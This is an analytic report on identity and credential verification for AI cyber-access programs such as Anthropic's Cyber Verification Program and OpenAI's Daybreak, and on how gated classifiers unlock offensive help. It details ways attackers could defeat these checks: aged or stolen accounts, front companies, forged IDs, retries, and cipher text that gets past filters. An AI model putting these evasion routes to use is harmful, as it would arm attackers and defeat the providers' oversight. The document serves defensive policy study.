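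Waiting is less of an obstacle to an attacker who plans ahead. Suppose a provider trusts accounts after six months of a $20 subscription. An attacker would pay $120 for one account and $6,000 for fifty, but the fifty would take no longer because they can all age at the same time. The attacker can use an AI model to fill their chat histories with harmless questions. This requirement would stop someone who wants to attack a company next week, but probably not a government agency that is preparing for next year.

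An attacker can buy an aged account instead of waiting to build up a history. If a six-month-old account sells for $200, its history is at most a $200 barrier. The provider sees the same record before and after the sale, although it may notice a change in location, device or behavior. A stolen account or access key has the same effect, since the thief inherits the victim's history. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen key for an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

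The methods Google has documented mostly involve large numbers of accounts. One group tried to use a public program that registers premium accounts, immediately cancels them, and can reportedly get past CAPTCHAs and text-message checks. Another used software that pools accounts from several AI providers. These tools are meant to avoid usage limits and the effects of bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that software combining many accounts or keys can also hide an individual user's pattern of requests from safety monitoring. A single account's history may then contain only a fragment of an attacker's project, or a mix of requests from many people that doesn't describe any one of them.

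A rule that trusted only older accounts would exclude disposable ones, at least until attackers adapted. Requiring payment would also exclude some attackers. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google considers the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. But the same article describes a server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes underground services that resell unauthorized access to powerful models, so attackers can use access that someone else has paid for.

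Even a genuine history that belongs to the right person may be weak evidence of intent. Many companies pay outsiders bounties for reporting security flaws, and a record of these payments is good evidence of useful security work. One attacker in the Anthropic report claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a provider could have confirmed both payments and still given access to a criminal.

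### What context is good for

Stated purposes still help the model write a good answer. If a student defending a server says its email service has to stay online, the model can avoid suggestions that would shut it down. The provider doesn't need to verify this kind of information.

A stated purpose can also make an answer safer by narrowing it. Someone who wants to clean an infected computer needs to know how to find and remove the malware. If the model explains only that, an attacker who lied about having an infected computer gets instructions for removing malware, which are much less useful to them than instructions for writing it. This doesn't work when the honest purpose requires dangerous help. A tester who has permission to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs a working exploit, just as an attacker would.

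Chat history can also expose careless attackers. The Iranian group that posed as a student asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of the server controlling its malware and the script's encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the attackers' wider campaign. A change of story can also suggest misuse, as when the attacker linked to China mentioned a competition only after Gemini declined to help. But honest users also tend to explain themselves after a refusal, and an attacker can hide the change by opening a new chat.

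Context is most clearly useful as evidence against a user. A stated harmful purpose is more informative than a stated good one, because people with harmful intentions often claim good ones, while well-meaning people rarely claim to intend harm, since doing so usually gets them a worse response. The exceptions are mostly people who are joking, writing fiction or testing the model, and a refusal generally does them little harm. Consistent with this, Anthropic's cyber program prohibits any request with stated malicious intent in every access tier, including the tiers for professionals who attack systems with permission.

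The difference is large enough to matter even if very few attackers admit what they are doing. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 100,000 users are malicious. If 5% of the malicious users state a harmful purpose and one in 100,000 legitimate users does so as a joke, about six people state a harmful purpose, and five of them mean it. Malicious users make up about 83% of this small group, compared with 0.1% of all users.

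Among the 99,994 users who don't state a harmful purpose, 95 are malicious, which is still almost 0.1%. The provider has learned a lot about the six users who did state one, but almost nothing about the rest. A stated harmful purpose is therefore a good reason to refuse a request, but the provider shouldn't treat its absence as a reason to answer.

Attackers will learn to hide their purpose, so the rule will catch fewer of them over time. But a stated harmful purpose can still be a reason to refuse, unlike a stated good purpose, which becomes useless as a signal when attackers copy it. If the share of attackers who admit their purpose fell from 5% to 0.5%, about a third of the people who state a harmful purpose would still mean it, far above the 0.02% threshold for refusing in the earlier example.

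The same reasoning explains why a credential shouldn't override a stated bad purpose. In that example, about one credential holder in 100,000 was malicious. Using the original 5% figure, if credential holders in each group state harmful purposes as often as everyone else does, a holder who states one has about a 5% chance of being malicious. The credential still lowers the risk, since that chance is much lower than 83%. But it is more than 200 times the threshold, so the provider should refuse.

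## What is verified, and how hard it is to fake

A provider might want to establish five things about an applicant: who they are, who they work for, what they are competent to do, whether they have authority over the system or material involved, and what they intend. Documents can provide evidence of all of these except intent. A malicious employee of a respected security firm could submit a genuine passport, authentic proof of employment and excellent qualifications, and a real contract to test a client's network.

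Anthropic publishes detailed entry requirements for its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organizations whose core work is attacking systems with permission, and Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. Each higher tier requires more evidence.

### Identity

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona collects both, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Applicants need the physical document. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots, mobile driver's licenses, temporary paper IDs or employee badges.

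Anyone with a passport who is willing to use their own name can usually pass this identity check in a few minutes, whether their intentions are honest or malicious. The check is harder for applicants who want to hide their identity. They need a forged document, a stolen document and a way to get past the selfie check, or an accomplice who will apply for them using genuine documents.

Passing the check therefore says very little about how someone will use the model, and its main value is deterrence.

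### Employer

An organization provides its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying verifies their identity. An owner or administrator of the organization's Claude account must submit the application, using an email address at the organization's domain if it has one.

A registration number shows that a company exists, but anyone can look up a real company's number. The email address is better evidence that the applicant belongs to the company, because an outsider would need to break into its email system or get help from an employee. (A reviewer still has to notice if the domain is a lookalike.)

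For a real security team, the main burden is finding the right administrator. An attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because they can register a new company with a genuine number and a matching email domain. So the value of this check depends heavily on the employer. A hospital with a long-established security team has patients, a reputation and managers who can discipline staff, which make legitimate use more likely. A company registered last month may have none of these.

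Organizations applying for Defense Access also describe their security work, confirm they have certain account protections, and accept the program's terms. They don't have to prove professional skill, so this tier relies mainly on identity and employer.

### Competence

Red Team Access requires professional evidence. A penetration-testing firm needs one of the following in its own name:

- a recent CVE credit, which means that the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities names the firm as having found one
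- a listing as an organization that can assign entries in that catalog
- full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a testing accreditation, such as one from CREST, which assesses security firms.

Since one proof is enough, an attacker needs only the one that is easiest to get. That is probably the CVE credit, because it can come from reporting a single flaw, while membership and accreditation involve another organization's judgment of the firm. A skilled attacker can find a flaw as easily as a skilled defender can. The credit may also be getting easier to earn, since anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code without being verified.

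A CVE credit is weak evidence of good conduct as well as skill, because the finder usually reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. But someone can report one flaw and keep the next one secret. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so reviewers can reject a firm whose only evidence is a trivial finding.

A smaller firm without any of these proofs can use the alternative described earlier, but it has to meet all the requirements, and each one adds to the work of faking an application. An attacker can register a company and wait out the required year, and an AI model can write the firm's website in an afternoon. Evidence of recent client work may not be much harder to fake, because Anthropic accepts a redacted test report or statement of work. Redaction protects the client's secrets, but it may also remove the name a reviewer would need to contact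 the client.

The two certified testers are probably the hardest part to fake. A reviewer can look up a certificate in the issuer's directory, so an attacker must name real certificate holders. But the directory may not show where those people work, so the attacker could list two testers who have no connection to the firm. The reviewer would have to contact the testers to confirm that they work there.

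In-house red teams, which attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses, must show that the organization has a security program. Accepted proof includes a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. Applicants also name the team and its leader, and provide certifications, public research or a redacted internal test report. A large bank with an established team can easily provide all this. An attacker could invent a small consultancy much more easily than an organization with a year of public bounty payments.

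Anthropic prefers independently checkable sources to screenshots and LinkedIn profiles, which makes all of this evidence harder to fake. It recommends links to public registries, certification directories and issuers' pages, or a full, dated document if no public link exists. A firm's own website counts for some items, such as a description of its services.

These proofs exclude most unskilled applicants but, like the virologist's doctorate, they don't separate honest experts from malicious ones.

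### Authority

The owner's consent separates a penetration test from a break-in, so evidence that the owner has authorized the test would help a provider more than another certificate. Providers check this kind of evidence least directly.

Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The confirmation is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic doesn't describe any step in which a reviewer sees the approvals. A dishonest team can make this promise as easily as an honest team that already works this way.

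Firms that work for clients need a separate approval to offer that service. They explain how it runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer signs off. The sign-off makes a named person responsible, but it doesn't show that a particular client agreed to a particular test. Specialized Access has the strictest rule. Applicants must show they are authorized to test critical infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

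OpenAI limits its Daybreak program to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but its published application steps don't include checking that permission for each system.

Authority is hard to verify in advance because it changes with every job. A firm may have permission to test one client's web servers this week and another client's payment system next week, so a single check at the start can't cover both.

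Providers could test directly whether an applicant controls a system. Anthropic already does this for a different purpose, by having applicants who use Claude through certain cloud services run a command to show that they administer the cloud account. The owner of a system undergoing a security assessment might be able to complete a similar test in a few minutes. However, an outside tester would need the client's help with every job, and an intruder who had already taken over the system could also pass. The test would be most useful against people who want help getting into a system they don't yet control.

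### Intent

Applicants to Anthropic's program describe what their team does and how it will use Claude, and OpenAI considers the intended use case. These descriptions help a reviewer choose the right tier. They are weak evidence of intent, because an applicant can make them up just as a user can make up a purpose in a chat.

Background checks come closest to evidence of intent. Organizations applying for Red Team or Specialized Access must attest that they run them. A check can reveal a criminal record but not a plan to cause harm, and someone with a clean record can form such a plan after approval. Anthropic mostly has to take the organization's word that the checks happen, and a front company could easily lie about them.

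### How OpenAI's checks compare

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two levels. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and set up extra account security before they verify their identity. OpenAI may also ask about their work but, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish a list of professional proofs. Both companies' programs therefore rely mainly on identity for individuals.

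OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organizations. An administrator submits an intake form, and Persona then emails the contact named on it to complete a Know Your Business check, the company equivalent of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then assesses whether the organization is eligible and suitable, considering risk, the verification results and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Daybreak Red, the higher level, requires separate approval and isn't open to individual applications.

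Anthropic's detailed list helps a small honest firm prepare, but an attacker can also learn from it exactly what to fake. OpenAI's broader criteria give both less guidance. Both programs use Persona, so someone who gets a false identity past it for one program may have a good chance with the other, although the companies add their own reviews and may have chosen different settings.

### How accurate remote identity checks are

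Software for remote identity checks usually tests whether an identity document is genuine, compares its photo with a selfie, and looks for signs that the selfie shows a mask, a printed photo or a screen instead of a live person. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for all three tasks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally.

Document checking was the weakest part. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on tests of seven products, using IDs from Maryland and California and fakes supplied through a government lab. Five accepted more fakes than the DHS threshold allowed. One product accepted 13.8% of the fakes but rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Microblink, which sells identity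 software, puts the threshold at 10%. It says its own product accepted 0.88% of fakes, rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, and was the only one to meet every threshold.

Face matching went better. Ten of 16 products met all the thresholds, and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes tests of 18 products that detect fake selfies. Only four kept the share of accepted fakes within the threshold. Three were among the six "active" products, which ask the user for an action such as blinking or turning their head. The fourth was one of 12 "passive" products, which only analyze the image. It accepted 1.7% of the fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users.

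Different attackers have to beat different parts of the check. Someone with a stolen passport has a genuine document, but their face doesn't match the photo. Someone who puts their own photo on a forged ID does match it and is present for the check, so only the document check can stop them, unless the provider also compares the details with official records. The poor results for document checks therefore matter most for catching people who use invented names.

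DHS didn't name the products in its results, so these figures can't be applied directly to Persona. The reports also don't describe the fake documents as AI-generated, and the evidence on AI-generated documents is mixed. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that publicly available image generators could imitate the general look of an ID but not the structural and forensic details of a real one, and concluded that people may be overestimating the risk. But the study relied on experts inspecting selected examples, so it doesn't show how often a commercial check would accept such an image.

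*FantasyID* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment, warning that image tools can produce realistic-looking forgeries within minutes. It also reports a shortage of public data for testing detectors, mainly because authorities restrict tampering with official documents and publishing personal information. Software may accept a forgery that an expert would catch, and public research can't yet establish how often that happens.

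Even an excellent document check is a poor test for malice, because malicious applicants can use their own IDs. Suppose a product has the error rates that Microblink reports, and one malicious applicant in ten uses a forgery while the rest use genuine documents. About 97% of legitimate applicants would pass, and so would about 87% of malicious ones. Legitimate applicants would be only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as malicious ones, even though the product catches more than 99% of forgeries.

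Identity checks also reject honest people. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial fake-selfie detectors on 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine selfies. On average, the products rejected 4% in office lighting with staff helping, 8% when volunteers took the pictures with an automated app, and 14% in dim light. A few poor products raised these averages, and the median in dim light was 4%. With one phone model, one product rejected 66% of genuine selfies in dim light but almost none in office light.

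### What repeated applications do to a filter

Honest people often fail for reasons like these, so providers let applicants try again. Anthropic allows several attempts within the identity check and suggests better lighting or a different ID. But retries also give malicious applicants more chances to pass.

Suppose that a check passes 90% of legitimate applicants and 5% of malicious ones on each attempt, and that everyone who fails keeps trying until they reach the limit. If earlier attempts don't affect later ones, the results are:

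| Attempts allowed | Legitimate applicants who pass | Malicious applicants who pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 14% | 7 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 2.5 |

The first few retries help legitimate applicants a lot, since almost all of them pass within three attempts. Further attempts almost exclusively help malicious applicants.

In practice, attempts affect one another. An attacker who learns why an application failed can improve the next one, so the true figures could be worse than those in the table. They could also be better if the provider compares applications. An honest firm that reapplies usually has the same staff and address, perhaps with a new certificate. A firm that reapplies a week later with two entirely different testers should be checked more closely.

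A rejected applicant to Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends this mainly for people whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team reviews slower. Specialized Access has no target. At the target speeds, ten consecutive applications would take about 12 weeks for Defense Access and nearly seven months for Red Team Access. This would slow an attacker who keeps reapplying, but one with several front companies could submit their applications at the same time.

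The wait burdens honest applicants too, particularly teams with urgent problems. Anthropic reduces this burden by giving Red Team and Specialized applicants access to any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application.

OpenAI says applicants who fail an individual identity check can try again only if the verification page offers another attempt. Its support staff can't overrule a decision or reveal details of the checks behind it. These restrictions give attackers less to learn from, but honest applicants may not know what to fix. Anthropic lets people who have used all their identity-check attempts contact its staff, who will look into the problem. Human review can correct mistakes that further automated attempts would only repeat, but attackers can also try to persuade the reviewer.

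### OpenAI's verification fault

A provider can also make mistakes when it records or processes the results. OpenAI found and fixed a technical fault in its verification process, and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts the fault had affected. It accepted responsibility and emailed users asking them to reapply. OpenAI would review these applications under its current requirements and didn't guarantee that anyone would regain access.

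In its notice, OpenAI doesn't explain the fault or say how many accounts it affected. Asking people to verify again suggests OpenAI could no longer rely on the original approvals, but doesn't mean any of those users were malicious.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported that a technical fault had ended their access after more than a month. The user verified again at OpenAI's request and was found ineligible. Support staff reportedly said they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user reported losing access when a paid plan lapsed, then failing a new check with the same identity information that had passed before.

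Nobody has independently confirmed these individual complaints, and people whose checks went smoothly have little reason to post. If the accounts are accurate, OpenAI may have changed its requirements between the two checks, or the checks may give inconsistent results. The users can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the reasons for its decisions. The fault didn't affect everyone, and OpenAI told users whose access hadn't changed that they didn't need to verify again because of it.

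## How a credential changes what the model will answer

Approving an applicant changes the model's answers only if the provider's systems act on the approval. When a request arrives, they have to check whether the account is approved, relax the safeguards the approval covers, and leave the rest in place. Wybitul set out a general design for this in 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their cyber programs.

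### A design with four parts

The provider works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into content categories, each covering one subject at one level of risk. It then chooses a verification requirement for each category. While the model writes an answer, the system checks whether the answer belongs to one of the categories. If it does and the user lacks the required credential, the system's response can range from extra logging to a refusal.

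In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. A user who asks about these proteins without the certification gets a message naming the credential they need instead of an answer.

Drawing up the categories takes a lot of expert judgment. Existing rules, such as laboratory biosafety levels, mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, and categories that broad would include much harmless knowledge. Wybitul therefore proposes dividing the work on a dangerous pathogen into components, such as buying, growing and purifying it and running the specialized equipment, and rating each one separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for this approach, because its schedules list both chemical weapons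 and their precursors. But biology may be harder to divide, because a technique for growing bacteria is not as clearly bounded as a named chemical.

The design checks the model's answer because users can disguise a question in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the sensitive knowledge. (This isn't a complete defense. One of the attacks that Wybitul cites uses cipher characters to get text past a filter.)

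The system's response depends on the category's risk and on its confidence that the answer belongs in that category. When confidence is high, it can refuse at once. In a borderline case, it can let the model finish, keep more detailed logs, and send the answer for a further safety check before the user receives it. Wybitul also suggests steering the model toward a safer answer, or tightening restrictions on users who repeatedly ask for material they aren't approved to see. These intermediate responses matter because classifications in the grey zone will often be uncertain, and refusing every doubtful case would bring back much of the over-refusal the design is supposed to reduce.

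### Three ways to build it

The simplest method is to train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the one that matches their credentials. This offers strong protection because an attacker can't trick a model into revealing something it never learned. But the number of models doubles with each added category, so a provider that let users unlock five categories in any combination would need 32. Wybitul considers this method impractical because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of versions.

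Another method keeps one model but stores the knowledge for each category in its own small part, called an expert module. Building it would take several steps:

1. Developers remove the sensitive knowledge from an existing model through unlearning.
2. They train a new model to imitate the cleaned one, and add a module for each category.
3. During this training, examples about virology change only the virology module. This technique is called gradient routing, after the gradients that determine how training adjusts each part of a model.
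4. The new model also learns to activate a module only when it is writing about that module's subject.

When a user asks about viruses, the virology module activates. A mechanism outside the model detects this, looks up the user's credentials, and blocks the answer if the user isn't approved. An attacker who kept the module switched off would also lose access to the knowledge stored in it.

This would remove a weakness of external classifiers, which are sometimes less capable than the models they guard. But Wybitul describes the method as entirely theoretical. It also starts with unlearning, which often hides knowledge without removing it. If some virology stayed in the main part of the model, an attacker could reach it without activating the module. Knowledge about antibodies also overlaps with ordinary immunology, so a module broad enough to contain the dangerous parts might activate for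 many harmless questions.

The third method adapts the external classifiers that providers already run to recognize content categories and check a user's credentials. Classifiers have blocked harmful content in practice, but when Wybitul wrote, nobody had tested any of the three methods for sorting answers into risk categories.

### What verification costs honest users

A provider can use verification to unlock requests the model now refuses, or to restrict requests it now answers for everyone. Suppose a model refuses exploit-validation requests from 100 honest penetration testers, and the provider then offers verification. If 60 of them verify, the model answers those 60 and still refuses the other 40, so no honest tester is worse off. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement for users, and argues that safety need not suffer if the verification is rigorous enough to deter the overwhelming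 majority of adversaries.

Now suppose the model already answers a biology question for 100 honest students, and the provider starts to require a credential. Students who verify must do extra work to get the same answer, and those who can't verify lose access to it. The provider may still decide that the requirement is worthwhile because it makes decomposition attacks harder. Wybitul suggests measuring the burden on honest users with a partial rollout, then adjusting the strictness of the verification and the sensitivity of the classifier.

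A provider with a verified route for professionals may find it easier to tighten the safeguards for everyone else, so verification could burden honest users who don't have a credential. Anthropic's classifiers became more cautious shortly before its program expanded. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily gave that model a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. Anthropic attributes the change to the model's capabilities, so this isn't evidence that the program caused it. But people without a credential face the extra false alarms whatever the cause.

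Wybitul also considers a badly calibrated system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, including harmless ones. It would affect about 0.85% of requests, the estimate mentioned earlier.

That figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset that groups a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude by topic and gives each topic's share of the total. Wybitul took the most detailed topic labels and kept those containing text such as "microb", "virus", "immune" or "infect", then removed those containing "nutri", "tweet", "agric" or "sexual health" to avoid obvious mistakes. The remaining topics made up 0.85% of the total, or 8,500 conversations in a million. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

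Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound, since a real system would restrict far fewer questions. That is probably right for the free and Pro users in the dataset, although the search would miss a pathogen question filed under a topic like "help with homework". But the dataset leaves out business customers and companies that use Claude through their own software, and professional biologists may be more common among them.

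By these figures, the rule would affect 0.85% of conversations overall but more than a quarter of those about biology. It would probably also affect more than 0.85% of users at least once. If someone had 50 conversations, each with an independent 0.85% chance of being about pathogens, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one was. Because interests vary between people, fewer users would be affected than this suggests, but their share would still be higher than the share of conversations.

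Wybitul compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse, and concludes that providers would probably accept the added friction. However, the burden of verification depends on who is asked. Biologists who can verify do so once and then continue working, which is better than being wrongly refused every time, but those who can't get the credential are in effect refused whenever they are asked to verify.

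Both companies' cyber programs mainly open things that are otherwise closed, so they are closer to the penetration-testing example than to the biology one.

### One request through Daybreak

OpenAI's system combines an account check, classifiers and separately trained models. For example, a security engineer might want to use GPT‑6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, to confirm that a patch has fixed a flaw in her company's billing system. She connects through OpenAI's API, which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide describes what has to happen before she gets an answer.

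OpenAI must first approve her company for Daybreak Blue. An owner of the company's API organization then turns on Blue for a project, which is a section of the account with its own access keys. Someone who owns only the project can't do this, and the default project isn't eligible. The change can take about 15 minutes to apply.

The engineer's software then sends the request with a key from that project. The request names the model, `gpt-6-sol`, and sets `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`. If she forgets this setting, she gets the standard safeguards even though her company has approval. She may not notice, because an ordinary answer looks the same either way. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users turn on a switch instead.

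The system-level safeguards come next and can block the request, slow it down, or send it to a fallback model. Blue relaxes these safeguards, but OpenAI's descriptions differ on how much. According to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, Blue access to the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol removes them. According to the later troubleshooting guide, Daybreak reduces some cyber-related blocks, but approved users' requests may still fail if they look offensive, abusive or too ambiguous.

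If the request gets past those safeguards, the model can still refuse it. The engineer can often tell which happened, because a system-level block may appear as an error such as `cyber_policy`, while a model-level refusal is a written reply. An unexpected error may mean she used the wrong project or setting. If she has checked those and the model itself declines, she may need a different model.

Requiring the setting in each request lets the company limit the approval to the work that needs it. A customer-service chatbot in another project keeps the standard safeguards, as do routine requests in the same project that omit the setting. But OpenAI can't tell from the setting whether the engineer or someone else with the project's key sent the request.

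The effect of the approval also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Daybreak Red. OpenAI is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. GPT‑6.1 Terra also requires Red. All Red organizations can use GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, but GPT‑6 Cyber requires a further approval.

Anthropic attaches approval to people and workspaces. A company that uses Claude through the API assigns the program to a workspace other than the default one and adds the users who need it. A company on the Enterprise plan assigns the program to a role, such as "penetration tester". On the smaller Team plan, every user gets access automatically, so a company can't limit it to its security staff.

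### What the tiers permit

The table shows the work that OpenAI and Anthropic permit at each level.

| Tier | Who can get access | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organizations with separate approval | Advanced vulnerability research, developing and validating exploits, authorized security testing |
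| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Security operations, responding to attacks, analyzing malware, building ways to detect attacks, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, developing exploits and other offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |

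Anthropic's three tiers include the same models but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic says it offers "reduced blocking classifiers". It previously separated customers by model, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains that it kept Claude Mythos for members of Project Glasswing. OpenAI still separates customers partly by model, since only Red includes the models it trained specifically for cybersecurity.

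Daybreak Red resembles Wybitul's idea of separate models, but it doesn't offer the same protection. In Wybitul's version, the ordinary model lacks the restricted knowledge. OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, has much of the same ability as GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, so a jailbreak of it could still be very useful to an attacker. On a test of turning a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a full exploit, Sol performed best within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol also did better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on a different test with fewer defenses in place.

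A credential for one subject doesn't relax the safeguards on others. Anthropic's program changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about dangerous pathogens gets the same treatment as anyone else. Biology has its own access programs. This separation follows Wybitul's principle of tying each credential to a category, although the companies' categories are much broader. An organization with Red Team Access, for example, doesn't apply separately for each kind of exploit.

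Some activities are off limits in every Anthropic tier, including extortion, destroying data on a large scale, and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so nobody can use it. Help Net Security reports that Red Team Access still has real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and on testing high-risk safety systems.

A classifier can enforce only some of the limits in the table. It can recognize a request to deploy ransomware by its wording, but it can't verify whether a bank agreed to a penetration test. Red Team Access therefore removes a technical obstacle to unauthorized tests as well as authorized ones.

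### How much approval unlocks

Both companies have published their own tests of what approval unlocks, in which they ran the same tasks under different access settings. The tests didn't involve approved customers doing their own work, so they provide no evidence about how often customers misuse their access.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced cyber requests, such as building a chain of exploits, bypassing a login, or gaining greater privileges on a computer. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, an earlier specialized model, completed 57.3%, and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%.

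Lifting the outer filter made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. Out of 1,000 requests, GPT‑5.6 Sol would complete about 15 with the filter and 20 without it, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber would complete 950. (OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests. With 200, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single answer.)

One published example is a request for a program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them may be able to access the victim's accounts. A professional tester might build the same program to show a client how much an intruder could take. The request includes no information about authorization. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber agreed to it. GPT‑5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber also refused, even though users need Red to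 access it.

The 2.0% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for the work OpenAI recommends it for, such as analyzing malware and checking patches, because OpenAI built the test around advanced offensive techniques. Blue may help a great deal with those tasks, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for them.

The results also don't show that the filter is weak, because the model refused nearly everything first and left the filter little to block. To measure the filter by itself, OpenAI would have to run GPT‑5.6‑Cyber behind the standard safeguards, a combination it doesn't report. The filter might block most of the 95%, in which case an attacker would have to defeat both layers.

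The test also measures willingness more than skill, because a response counts as completed if the model goes along with the request, even if the exploit it writes doesn't work. OpenAI has other evidence of GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's skill. Its researchers used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that together could let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protective barriers. They confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

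Anthropic's test measures whether a model can finish an entire operation. CyScenarioBench has 10 challenges in which the model plans and carries out a cyber operation over several stages. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each challenge under each of three settings, for 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security reported these results:

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
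| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as its 68% with Red Team Access. On these tasks, then, Red Team Access removed nearly all of the safeguards' effect, and the 16 failures with that access came from the limits of the model's ability.

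Fifty trials can't rule out occasional blocks. If Red Team Access blocked one trial in 20 on average, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no blocks in 50 trials. The five attempts at each challenge are probably similar, so the test provides less information than 50 unrelated tasks would.

The four successes under Defense Access are harder to interpret. This tier doesn't cover penetration testing, so the classifiers may have missed cases they should have stopped, or the successes may come from a challenge whose steps looked like permitted defensive work. The difference matters if an attacker gets Defense Access, which individuals can obtain mainly with an identity check. If every attempt at any task had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 57% chance of at least one success. But if all four successes came from the same unusually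 easy challenge, repeated attempts at the other challenges might all fail. Repeated blocked attempts would also give Anthropic something to investigate.

A blocked trial may still be harmful. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 trials "at some point", so the model could have completed several stages first, and the published results don't show how far it got. Without approval, every trial ended at the first prompt, before the model had done any of the work.

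The two companies' results also suggest that OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own refusals, while Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers outside the model. OpenAI's general-purpose model refused nearly all the advanced requests even without its outer filter, so OpenAI had to train another model for Red customers. Anthropic could open up the same model by changing its classifiers. Anthropic's system card is consistent with this. In tests of models working as agents, Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards that customers normally encounter, helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but also refused malicious requests least often.

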